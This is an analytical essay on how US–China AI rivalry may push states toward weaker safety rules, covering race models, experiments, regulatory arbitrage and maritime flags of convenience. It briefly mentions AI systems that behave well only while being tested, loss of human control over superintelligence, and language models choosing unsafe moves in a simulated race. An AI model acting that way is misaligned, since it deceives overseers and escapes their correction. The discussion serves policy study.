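# Great-power competition and the pull toward the least regulated AI

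## The argument and the words it uses

Great-power competition is rivalry between the most powerful states for military, economic and technological advantage. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rivals are mainly the United States and China. A common worry is that this rivalry penalises caution. If one country requires developers to do safety work before releasing a powerful system and another does not, the second may get powerful AI first. A government that foresees this has a reason to require less safety work.

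The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle new and complex problems about as well as people can, or better. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against a Western race to AGI, argues that if Western countries race, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will then cut corners on safety by skipping or shortening testing, safeguards or oversight to finish sooner. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor remedy and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military applications from civilian ones. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no conventional strategic or military framework can contain AGI.

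Another worry is that AI built for competing governments might learn to serve one group of people rather than people generally. These governments want AI for their armies and police forces, and a ruling party may want it for itself.

### Safety work, regulation and bans

Safety work takes several forms, some far more burdensome than others. Developers can test a system for dangerous abilities before release, which takes skilled staff and delays the launch. Outside auditors can repeat the tests, and they have to keep doing so if the system keeps changing. Filters that block harmful requests use some computing power and annoy customers by blocking some harmless requests too. Security against theft costs money and slows the developer's own researchers. Human oversight, where a person has to approve what the system does, slows every decision for as long as the system is in use, so it would hinder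 an army in a fast-moving fight more than a hospital. Some safety work earns back the money spent on it, because a system that fails less often is a better product.

The most demanding measure is to stop development. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in all work on models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. His reasons appear in The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), which gathers experts' views on AGI from interviews, written answers and public statements. One reason was that a pause would at least show whether pausing is possible.

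Regulation sets binding conditions on how people build, sell or use AI, while a ban forbids the activity, temporarily or permanently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, is a draft ban that would halt dangerous AI development everywhere by capping computing power. The difference matters a great deal in a race. If a country leads its rival by a year, a testing rule that delays its developers by one month leaves it eleven months ahead, but an open-ended ban lets the rival catch up unless the rival stops too.

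The two can be hard to tell apart. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to prove that their systems stay safe as they become more capable, and says that if this is too hard, governments should restrict AI to forms that allow such proofs. That rule would ban any AI that doesn't qualify. People also disagree widely about what is feasible. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025) puts the chance that the world pauses its rush to AGI at about two in three, while one commenter on that estimate put it at one in a hundred.

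### Goertzel and Pitt's case against bans

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives an early and fairly complete argument that governments will not stop AGI. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI. Joel Pitt was his colleague at the company Novamente, and both worked on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. They followed Eliezer Yudkowsky in using "friendliness" to mean an AI system's disposition to act for the benefit of humans. They thought nobody could guarantee friendliness, so they looked for ways to make it more likely.

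They discuss regulation only briefly. They ask whether governments should regulate AGI with friendliness in mind, or whether this would only move the work to the few countries with more permissive policies, or underground, where nobody could see the dangers developing. They don't answer these questions. Their argument is about bans on AGI research, and it depends on what they call an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is close.

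If governments tried to ban AGI after a Sputnik moment, Goertzel and Pitt argue, some states would join, and others would see the benefits and press on. Diplomacy is slow even on threats as plain as nuclear weapons and pollution, and the technology would be moving at its fastest, so the states outside the ban would pull ahead during the talks. Even with an agreement, cheating would be hard to catch, because AGI research lacks the large physical effects that let other countries detect nuclear tests from far away. A ban that some states broke could then be worse than no ban, because the work would shift from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations" and the first AGI might come from people who cared less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt do allow that if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, there might be time to build something like the nuclear treaties.

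They think a ban before the Sputnik moment would fail for different reasons. Nobody could define the boundary between AGI research and "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI and reached no definite conclusion. Narrow AI is also too useful to give up. Wall Street firms would not abandon their trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs, and the US military would not abandon its planning software. If one country slowed down, others would speed up to gain the economic benefit.

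They concede that governments slowed nuclear power, and they say this happened because the economic gain was modest, the technology belonged to a single industry, everyone knew what the rules covered, and the risks were immediate. None of this was true of AGI in 2012. But by that explanation, control gets easier as definitions become clearer and dangers more immediate, and both can change.

Goertzel and Pitt accept that a leaky ban would slow AGI down somewhat, but they do not try to determine whether the extra time would outweigh the change in who gets there first, and their argument depends on that. A case against bans also needs further argument before it applies to regulation, since a rule that delays a project by a month gives developers little reason to move abroad.

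Bill Gates makes the same point about one-sided restraint in the Millennium Project's collection, saying that a pause that binds only "the good guys" probably hurts them. Russell counters that the risks are global, so winning the race brings no benefit unless safety is assured everywhere. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is more optimistic about a deal. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties in the middle of the Cold War because each side saw that it might lose more by refusing.

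### How the argument has aged

Goertzel and Pitt wrote that it seemed "remote and absurd" for any modern government to curb existing narrow AI, but this has proved wrong. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, bans some uses of narrow AI, including social scoring, and sets conditions on many others. China also regulated early, and Bengio judged in 2023 that it had moved fastest of all, though not for the same reasons as democracies. A weaker version of the prediction still holds, since no government has forced search engines back to the methods of 1997, the example Goertzel and Pitt gave, and neither the United States nor China has banned AGI research.

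They were also too pessimistic about definitions. Lawmakers have avoided the question of what counts as AGI by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Tallinn recommended this in 2023 because auditors can measure it, and the EU's act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The count is only an indirect measure of ability. If better methods reach the same ability with far less computing, as another contributor to the Millennium Project warned, many more people could build AGI and governments would have to police all of them.

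The same uncertainty makes it unclear whether cheating would be hard to detect. In 2012 it was reasonable to picture a few programmers building AGI on ordinary machines. Since then, the leading AI systems have come from enormous data centres, which are expensive and conspicuous. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel accepts that this is what makes a verified pause conceivable. He is responding to a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, under which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would agree to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. He argues that AGI will not need giant data centres for long and that his own system, Hyperon, can run across scattered ordinary computers, but this is a forecast about a system that has not yet reached AGI. The dw2 blog takes the opposite view, that small, decentralised laboratories are unlikely to gather enough computing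 power to get there first.

The record mostly supports Goertzel and Pitt's claim that treaties are slow. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews the START agreements, in which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals. START I, signed in 1991, took effect in 1994, and START II never took effect because the two governments disagreed over it. Both agreements had only two parties and covered objects that satellites can photograph. Goertzel quotes Anthropic as conceding that comparable arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

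### The United Nations, armies and spies in Goertzel's later work

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Goertzel as openly against AGI regulation. His own statements are a bit more mixed. He told the Millennium Project that some government regulation is beneficial, but that large corporations would probably end up controlling heavy-handed AI rules and using them to shut everyone else out. He also wrote the foreword to a book on global AGI governance by Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's director. In that foreword, which dw2 quotes at length, Goertzel wrote that the need for a globally participatory approach "cannot be overstated".

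Goertzel extends his 2012 argument to the United Nations. When the Millennium Project asked its experts what powers would make a UN convention on AGI effective, he answered that controlling AGI worldwide would take "global 1984-style fascist enforcement", because AGI runs on computers and will need fewer of them as the methods improve. He expected states to sign treaties and then disobey them. He still favoured agreements not to use AI for killing or spying, since he thought agreements that states often break were better than none, and he suggested an online voting network that could advise the UN. In Liron Shapira's 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he says a benevolent, democratic world government, which would make states keep such agreements, is a pleasant idea for science fiction but not where geopolitics is heading.

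Goertzel also links competition to the character of AI in these later statements. He told the Millennium Project that a government which took all AI for military purposes could cause human extinction. He thinks AI systems learn their values largely from what they do. Systems that learn by killing people, spying on them and selling them things they do not need might become "nasty super intelligences", while systems that teach children and help doctors might become beneficial ones. He also told Shapira that an AGI whose purpose is one country's dominance is less likely to lead to a good outcome than one that is warm toward everybody, and he presents this mainly as common sense. His examples come from armies and intelligence agencies (he worked on AI tools for military intelligence for years). He gives none from police forces or ruling parties, so that part of the claim needs separate evidence.

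Goertzel has a stake in this argument because he runs SingularityNET, which builds the decentralised AI he recommends as an alternative to control by governments and large companies.

### Six premises

Two claims come out of this material. The first is that great-power competition pulls states toward the least regulated AI. It needs four premises:

1. AI gives a state an advantage over its rivals.
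2. Safety rules slow down the state that imposes them.
3. Some state will regulate less than its rivals do.
4. International bodies cannot make regulating less unprofitable.

The second claim is that the contest produces AI with narrow friendliness, a disposition to benefit or obey one group, or to honour only a few values, in place of people generally. It needs two more:

5. The states that win such a contest build AI for armies, police forces and ruling parties.
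6. Systems built for those uses acquire narrow friendliness.

Goertzel and Pitt argue mainly for premises 3 and 4. They largely take premise 1 for granted, and Russell's objection applies to it, since an AI that its owner cannot control is a poor advantage. Premise 2 is trivially true of a ban, but for regulation it is a matter of degree, and its importance depends on how large the delay is compared with the lead. Premise 3 has to refer to a state with the chips, engineers and electricity to compete, because a permissive country without them gains nothing by being permissive. Premise 4 is compatible with a useful United Nations, since it requires only that no international body can take away the gain from regulating less.

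Either claim could be true without the other. A lightly regulated country could win with commercial AI made for schoolteachers and accountants. Competition would have rewarded it for cutting corners on safety, and its systems might well be dangerous, but nothing in their development would have taught them to favour one group of people. Conversely, a treaty could hold every country to the same safety rules, with effective inspections, while armies and police forces kept buying AI. Those systems could pass every reliability test and still serve nobody outside the chain of command. A government's very strict AI rules could even require loyalty to the ruling party.

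## Why falling behind rewards skipping safety work

Whether a country can accept the delay from a safety rule depends on how far it leads its rival and how much each side minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both factors in a simple mathematical model of a safety race, a contest in which each side can go faster by taking less care and a disaster may harm all sides.

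### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team thinks a rival's safe victory is than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is just as bad as a disaster. (The paper leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to its rival's success.)

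For great powers, each team represents a country, and s represents the amount of safety work its government requires.

### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If both take the same precautions, the leader wins. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to cut its own to just below s − D to win.

Winning this way is worth about s − D to the follower, because that is the probability that its AI works. Losing is worth s(1 − e), which is the probability that the leader's AI works times the value the follower puts on that outcome. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

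s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. So the leader can hold safety no higher than D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For a lead of 0.2 it works out like this:

| Enmity | Highest safety the leader can hold | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The teams can reach these levels in very small steps. Suppose enmity is 1 and both start at full safety. The follower is losing, so it cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and takes the lead. The leader only needs to drop to just under 1 to get it back. The follower then cuts a little more, and they keep alternating until the leader is down to 0.2 and the follower has no safety left to cut. With enmity at 0.5, they stop earlier, with the leader at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, because at that point the follower does equally well by losing.

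The follower still loses, and the winner is the more careful of the two. In the other versions of the model, too, the most capable team always wins and is never less careful than the teams it beats. The model therefore supports the claim that a competitor with little to lose can make the winner less careful simply by being willing to take the risk, but not the idea that the least regulated competitor comes first.

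### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster when teams draw their capabilities at random, for any number of teams and for three levels of knowledge. If enmity is 1, and capability can vary over a range twice as wide as safety can, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
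| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the danger rises because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The paper mentions one exception, where extra teams make the race safer. This happens when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

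Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Two such teams each win half the time. In the example, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point gains half a point in its chance of winning but adds a full point of danger in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so the cut is never worthwhile. If the same two teams learn that they are almost level, however, each can see that a small cut would decide the race. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

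### Lower enmity or a longer lead

The formula D/e supports two very different policies. One is to reduce enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. The other is to increase the lead, and doubling it allows exactly as much extra safety as halving the enmity. This is the basis of the case for staying ahead of a rival, because a country that is far enough in front can give up some of its lead to do safety work and still be ahead.

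Widening the lead can work against reducing enmity. The follower's enmity limits how much safety the leader can maintain, because the follower decides whether to undercut. Suppose a country has a lead of 0.2, its rival's enmity is 0.5, and it widens the lead to 0.3 by cutting the rival off from advanced chips. If this raises the rival's enmity to 0.8, the safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.375, even though the lead has grown by half. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses some of it for safety work, which a government may be unwilling to do if it considers every month of lead too valuable to give up.

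Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States should not race to stay ahead, for three reasons. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. A race could lead to war, because it would speed up the automation of warfare and make each side unsure of the balance of power. People could also lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are, whichever country builds it. They recommend that Washington work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. The model covers only the danger of losing control. If they are right about war, a longer lead has a drawback that D/e leaves out.

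### When two rivals can both hold back

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but real developers can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions' preparedness, rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is an ongoing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk generally grows as the firm gets further above the threshold.

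Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when the firms keep to the threshold. Whether pacing is stable depends on how dangerous racing is, the rate α at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and the rate β at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows.

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. This is the growth in profits that both give up by pacing, and the danger isn't big enough to justify it even when both slow down together.
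- If the danger is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing all the time is not. This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, so here it pays to slow down even against a rival that never does.
- In between, both are stable. Each firm is better off if both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

In one example, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. If two level firms both pace, each gets a payoff of 0.40 in the model's units, compared with about 0.34 if both race. But if the rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing straight away. That tiny difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though neither wants to.

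Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because firms that keep to a fast-rising threshold give up less growth. Pacing is also more attractive when firms are more patient or the danger is greater. But if safety starts too far behind, the leader won't wait for it to catch up.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and a leader that holds back lets this happen. The leader gives up its advantage because both firms then stay within the safe range. A government that believes its lead keeps it safe would find this hard to accept.

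Hidden capabilities undermine pacing in the middle range. Suppose firms learn about each other's systems only on release, six months after the work is done, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. A firm that secretly starts racing will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can start racing in response, but it can't undo the lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing holds only up to a certain delay, beyond which firms gain by cheating. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, such as through outside evaluators working inside the company.

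This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the two models give teams different ways to respond to what they learn. In the 2013 model, everyone chooses once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its safety. In the newer model, a firm can also punish a rival that speeds up, and the rival knows this. Openness about capabilities therefore seems useful mainly when competitors can watch each other continuously and respond quickly.

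### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Developers might rush even without a prize for coming first, because they are impatient or don't count the harm that their speed does to others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff" that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three.

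| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, if speed didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule, the one best for the three laboratories together, would nearly stop capability research while safety research continued. A milder rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

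How much of the gap the contest explains depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger that its own research creates, instead of a third of it, removing the contest afterward closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the failure to count the danger to others becomes the bigger cause.

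The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to spend 50%. The model therefore shows only that, on these assumptions, impatience and disregard for the danger to others would not be enough to make laboratories go that fast. It can't show that real laboratories rush because of the contest.

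Some of the other results bear on rivalry between countries. If one laboratory slows down to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research spending only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, all three race faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to 54%. A smaller prize helps a lot, as lower enmity does in the 2013 model. When the prize makes up a quarter of what the laboratories stand to gain instead of half, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%.

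Gan also finds that if all the laboratories published their results immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. That is a point in favour of the open development that Goertzel and Pitt wanted, but it leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the results.

### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 adults through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person ran an imaginary technology company and competed against one other participant.

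In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points (worth £2), and players who tied got 50 each. The winner then risked losing everything. The risk for a player who had always chosen Unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

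A player who is half a step behind gains a lot from a single Unsafe choice. If a race in the 90% group lasts exactly nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each ends up with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead, takes the whole prize and averages about 99 points, even with a 10% risk of losing everything. The other player averages 8.6, but also choosing Unsafe once would tie the race and raise that average to 54. If both choose Unsafe in all nine rounds, each averages 6.8 points.

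Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A test of each player's general appetite for risk also failed to predict how they played.

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this finding, which gives the paper its title, is fairly weak. It comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) in a version of the analysis that didn't account for first-round choices.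 Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with a larger lead.

The evidence that players copied each other is much stronger. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. That fits the 2013 model, where each side cuts its safety in small steps in response to the other, better than it fits a simple fear of being behind.

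The experiment has other limits. Every player had a rival, so it can't show how careful they would have been without one. Only winners risked a setback, and the setback hurt nobody else, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would score slightly higher than two who always chose Safe (61 points against 59 over nine rounds), so choosing Unsafe there was hardly reckless.

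### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compared 60 records of play from each of seven language models with 340 from people in the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

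Most models also stuck to a narrow set of strategies. A computer analysis sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, and the people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed just three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games, and the two Claude models almost always followed one of two. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano, whose overall rate of 54% was close to the human one, but half of its games didn't fit any common pattern.

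Models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when the instructions described the company executive they were playing as very willing to take risks than when the instructions described a very cautious one. A government that used such a model to plan its AI strategy could get almost any answer it wanted by changing how it described itself.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. That model was not one of the seven, but several of the seven are also small, cheap versions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would play, and even weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real race.

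### How well the assumptions fit real states

All of these models assume that safety work slows a team down. A commenter in LessWrong's *AI arms race* discussions objects that teams need some safety for their AI to work at all. If the first half of the safety scale doesn't slow a team down, because a system without it would be useless, then no team gains anything by going below 0.5. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 1, the leader can then hold safety at 0.7 instead of the original model's 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. The race would then affect only the safety work that customers and generals wouldn't miss, which may be the work that matters most. It includes precautions against rare disasters and against systems that behave well only while people are testing them.

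The models also assume that coming first brings a special reward. EA Forum's *AI race* page notes that the 2013 model fits technologies where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. A country that could come second and copy the winner within months has much less reason to take risks. Rendall and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether AI would bring such a reward. Some writers think a superintelligence could make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others expect spies to wipe out any advantage quickly. Enmity between states therefore depends partly on guesses about technology that nobody has built. American politicians often talk as if the question were settled. In 2024 a commission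 that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

States have some reasons to be more cautious than firms and some to be less. The firms in the pacing model lose only their profits in a disaster, but a government would also lose citizens, so it should be willing to hold back at a lower level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar point about firms that care about losses to society, and they think their results might apply to the United States and China. But states can also go to war, and many of them fear a rival's victory more than a company fears losing customers. A government can end the contest between its own laboratories by forcing them to obey a common rule, but nobody can impose one on two great powers without their agreement. States differ even more from the volunteers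 in the experiment, who were 28 on average and were playing for a few pounds.

A state may also be wrong about what its rival is doing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In the middle range of the pacing model, a side that expects its rival to race does best by racing, and the rival then has good reason to race too. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the American government could start a race because it is sure that one is already under way.

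## When rules decide where AI is built

A government that isn't racing against anyone may still weaken its safety rules because it fears losing companies to other countries. People call this worry regulatory competition, regulatory arbitrage or a race to the bottom, often interchangeably.

Regulatory competition means that governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, investment or capability. They can make the rules stricter as well as weaker, since strict rules may attract customers who want products they can trust. Companies engage in regulatory arbitrage when they move work to avoid a rule, for example by training a model abroad to avoid a testing requirement at home. This can happen even if neither government changes a law. A race to the bottom is regulatory competition that leaves every government with weaker rules than it would choose if a common standard bound them all.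 Countries that have weak rules simply because their voters want them are not in such a race.

Countries can race to the bottom on regulation even if no company moves, for example if the United States and China each drop a testing rule to get ahead of the other. Companies can also avoid rules without relocating. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines "avoision" of the EU's AI Act, in which a company defeats the purpose of the law without breaking it.

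### When competition improves rules

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that towns compete for residents through their policies, much as shops compete for customers. If he was right, competition should help good rules to spread. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, lists five conditions for this to work between countries:

1. Each government can make its own rules.
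2. Everyone can find out how well different rules work.
3. Governments can change course quickly when a better rule turns up.
4. People, companies and goods can switch cheaply from one jurisdiction (a territory with its own binding rules) to another.
5. One government's rules have no large effects on people elsewhere.

She argues that AI clearly meets only the first. Information about other countries' rules is public in theory, but it takes a team of specialised lawyers to make sense of it. The EU can't change course quickly because 27 member states have to cooperate. Moving is expensive for companies that depend on factories or on data centres with huge energy supplies, and immigration rules make it hard to bring their staff.

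Smuha argues that a country usually has its own reasons to regulate, because its citizens are the first to suffer from careless AI. She also describes situations where this reasoning fails. A country may build a system only for use abroad, such as one for cyberattacks, war or meddling in foreign elections. It may not see a system's effects as harmful, for instance if it places little value on privacy. It may also overlook harms that are slow to appear or hard to see.

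Her argument works better for a program that scores loan applications than for a very capable general model. Criminals can use such a model to attack hospitals on another continent, and if its developer loses control of it, the damage could spread to other countries. Suppose a precaution costs a country $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm worldwide. A country that would suffer 5% of the harm saves only $5 million, so it has no selfish reason to require the precaution. A country that would suffer 25% saves $25 million, so it does have one. Large countries therefore have more reason than small ones to regulate AI, even if they care only about themselves.

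Easy relocation makes this problem worse. Tiebout's argument depends on companies being able to escape pointless rules, but the same mobility lets them escape rules that protect foreigners. When moving costs are high, governments learn from one another more slowly, but each can be strict with less risk of losing companies.

Smuha would harmonise rules where harms cross borders and leave much of the rest to competition. A bad global rule would be a mistake everywhere at once, and no country would be using an alternative that could show what works better. Negotiators might also settle for whatever the least protective country would accept.

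### A game between governments and companies

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold look more closely at how a company responds to a rule. Their model starts with one government, which decides whether to regulate, and the companies in its market. If the government regulates, each company complies or evades. If a company evades, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, after which the company can leave the market. The model can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies complying while others evade, or with withdrawal.

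Suppose a company earns 100 a year in a country, and complying with a new rule costs it 30, leaving 70. Evading the rule costs 10 in lawyers and workarounds, plus a penalty of 50 if the government enforces it. Evading leaves the company with 90 if the government does nothing and 40 if it acts, so the company earns more on average by evading when the chance of enforcement is below 40%.

Suppose the company earns only 20 in a smaller country, where complying still costs 30. It would lose money by complying, so it will evade the rule if the chance of enforcement is below 20% and otherwise leave. A small country that enforces its rule strictly may therefore lose the product, and a government that foresees this may decide not to regulate. The example assumes that compliance costs the same in a small market as in a large one. That is roughly true of testing a model before release, but not of answering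 users' complaints.

In the international version, governments also compete with each other for investment and strategic advantage, and companies play them off against each other. The danger is regulatory capture, where rules come to reflect mostly what business wants. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cases against it, and many American technology companies chose Ireland. Ireland gets the jobs and tax revenue, while most of the people whose data is at stake live elsewhere. The capture was never complete, however. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, but only after a board of European regulators instructed it to impose a fine.

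The international game has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What governments and companies do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| International harmonisation | Governments reduce the differences through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rule-making | Reviews of large company mergers |
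| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on separate systems whatever the cost | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

A government that wants less arbitrage has to accept more fragmentation, because if it keeps out products made under weaker rules, companies must build separate versions or stay out of its market. *AI regulation* suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs to ease this trade-off, but that the high stakes will push many toward isolation. In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues expected countries to act alone on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits were clear. They thought a global agreement was unlikely in the near future. They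 most feared that companies would persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules.

The model helps sort cases, but it doesn't show how likely each outcome is. It also treats military advantage as one national interest among several, so it may understate how much a great power would give up to avoid depending on a rival's AI.

### Flags of convenience

In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that AI developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move to another. He compares them to early merchants who docked further along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Modern shipping is a closer comparison, because governments there found a partial remedy.

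A ship on the high seas is subject mainly to the law of the country where its owner registered it, whose flag it flies. Traditional maritime countries reserved their registers largely for ships that their own citizens owned. Panama let foreigners register ships too, and in 1922 two American passenger liners switched to its flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened a register in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, and American companies have run it ever since. Registers like these, known as flags of convenience, offer owners low taxes and the freedom to hire cheap foreign crews. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, though few of the owners live there.

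In shipping, relocating was very cheap and the harms fell on other countries. An owner could change a ship's flag by filling in forms, without changing the ship, the crew or the route. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, which collected the fees, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil that washed up in France. International law required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but the treaties never defined the term.

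European governments responded by using their control over ports. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships against international safety and pollution standards. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship in port until the owner repairs it, even if the country whose flag it flies never signed the relevant treaty. The authorities share their results, so a ship that fails in Rotterdam is likely to be inspected more closely in Lisbon. They also publish lists that grade flag countries by their ships' records, and inspect ships from countries with poor records more often.

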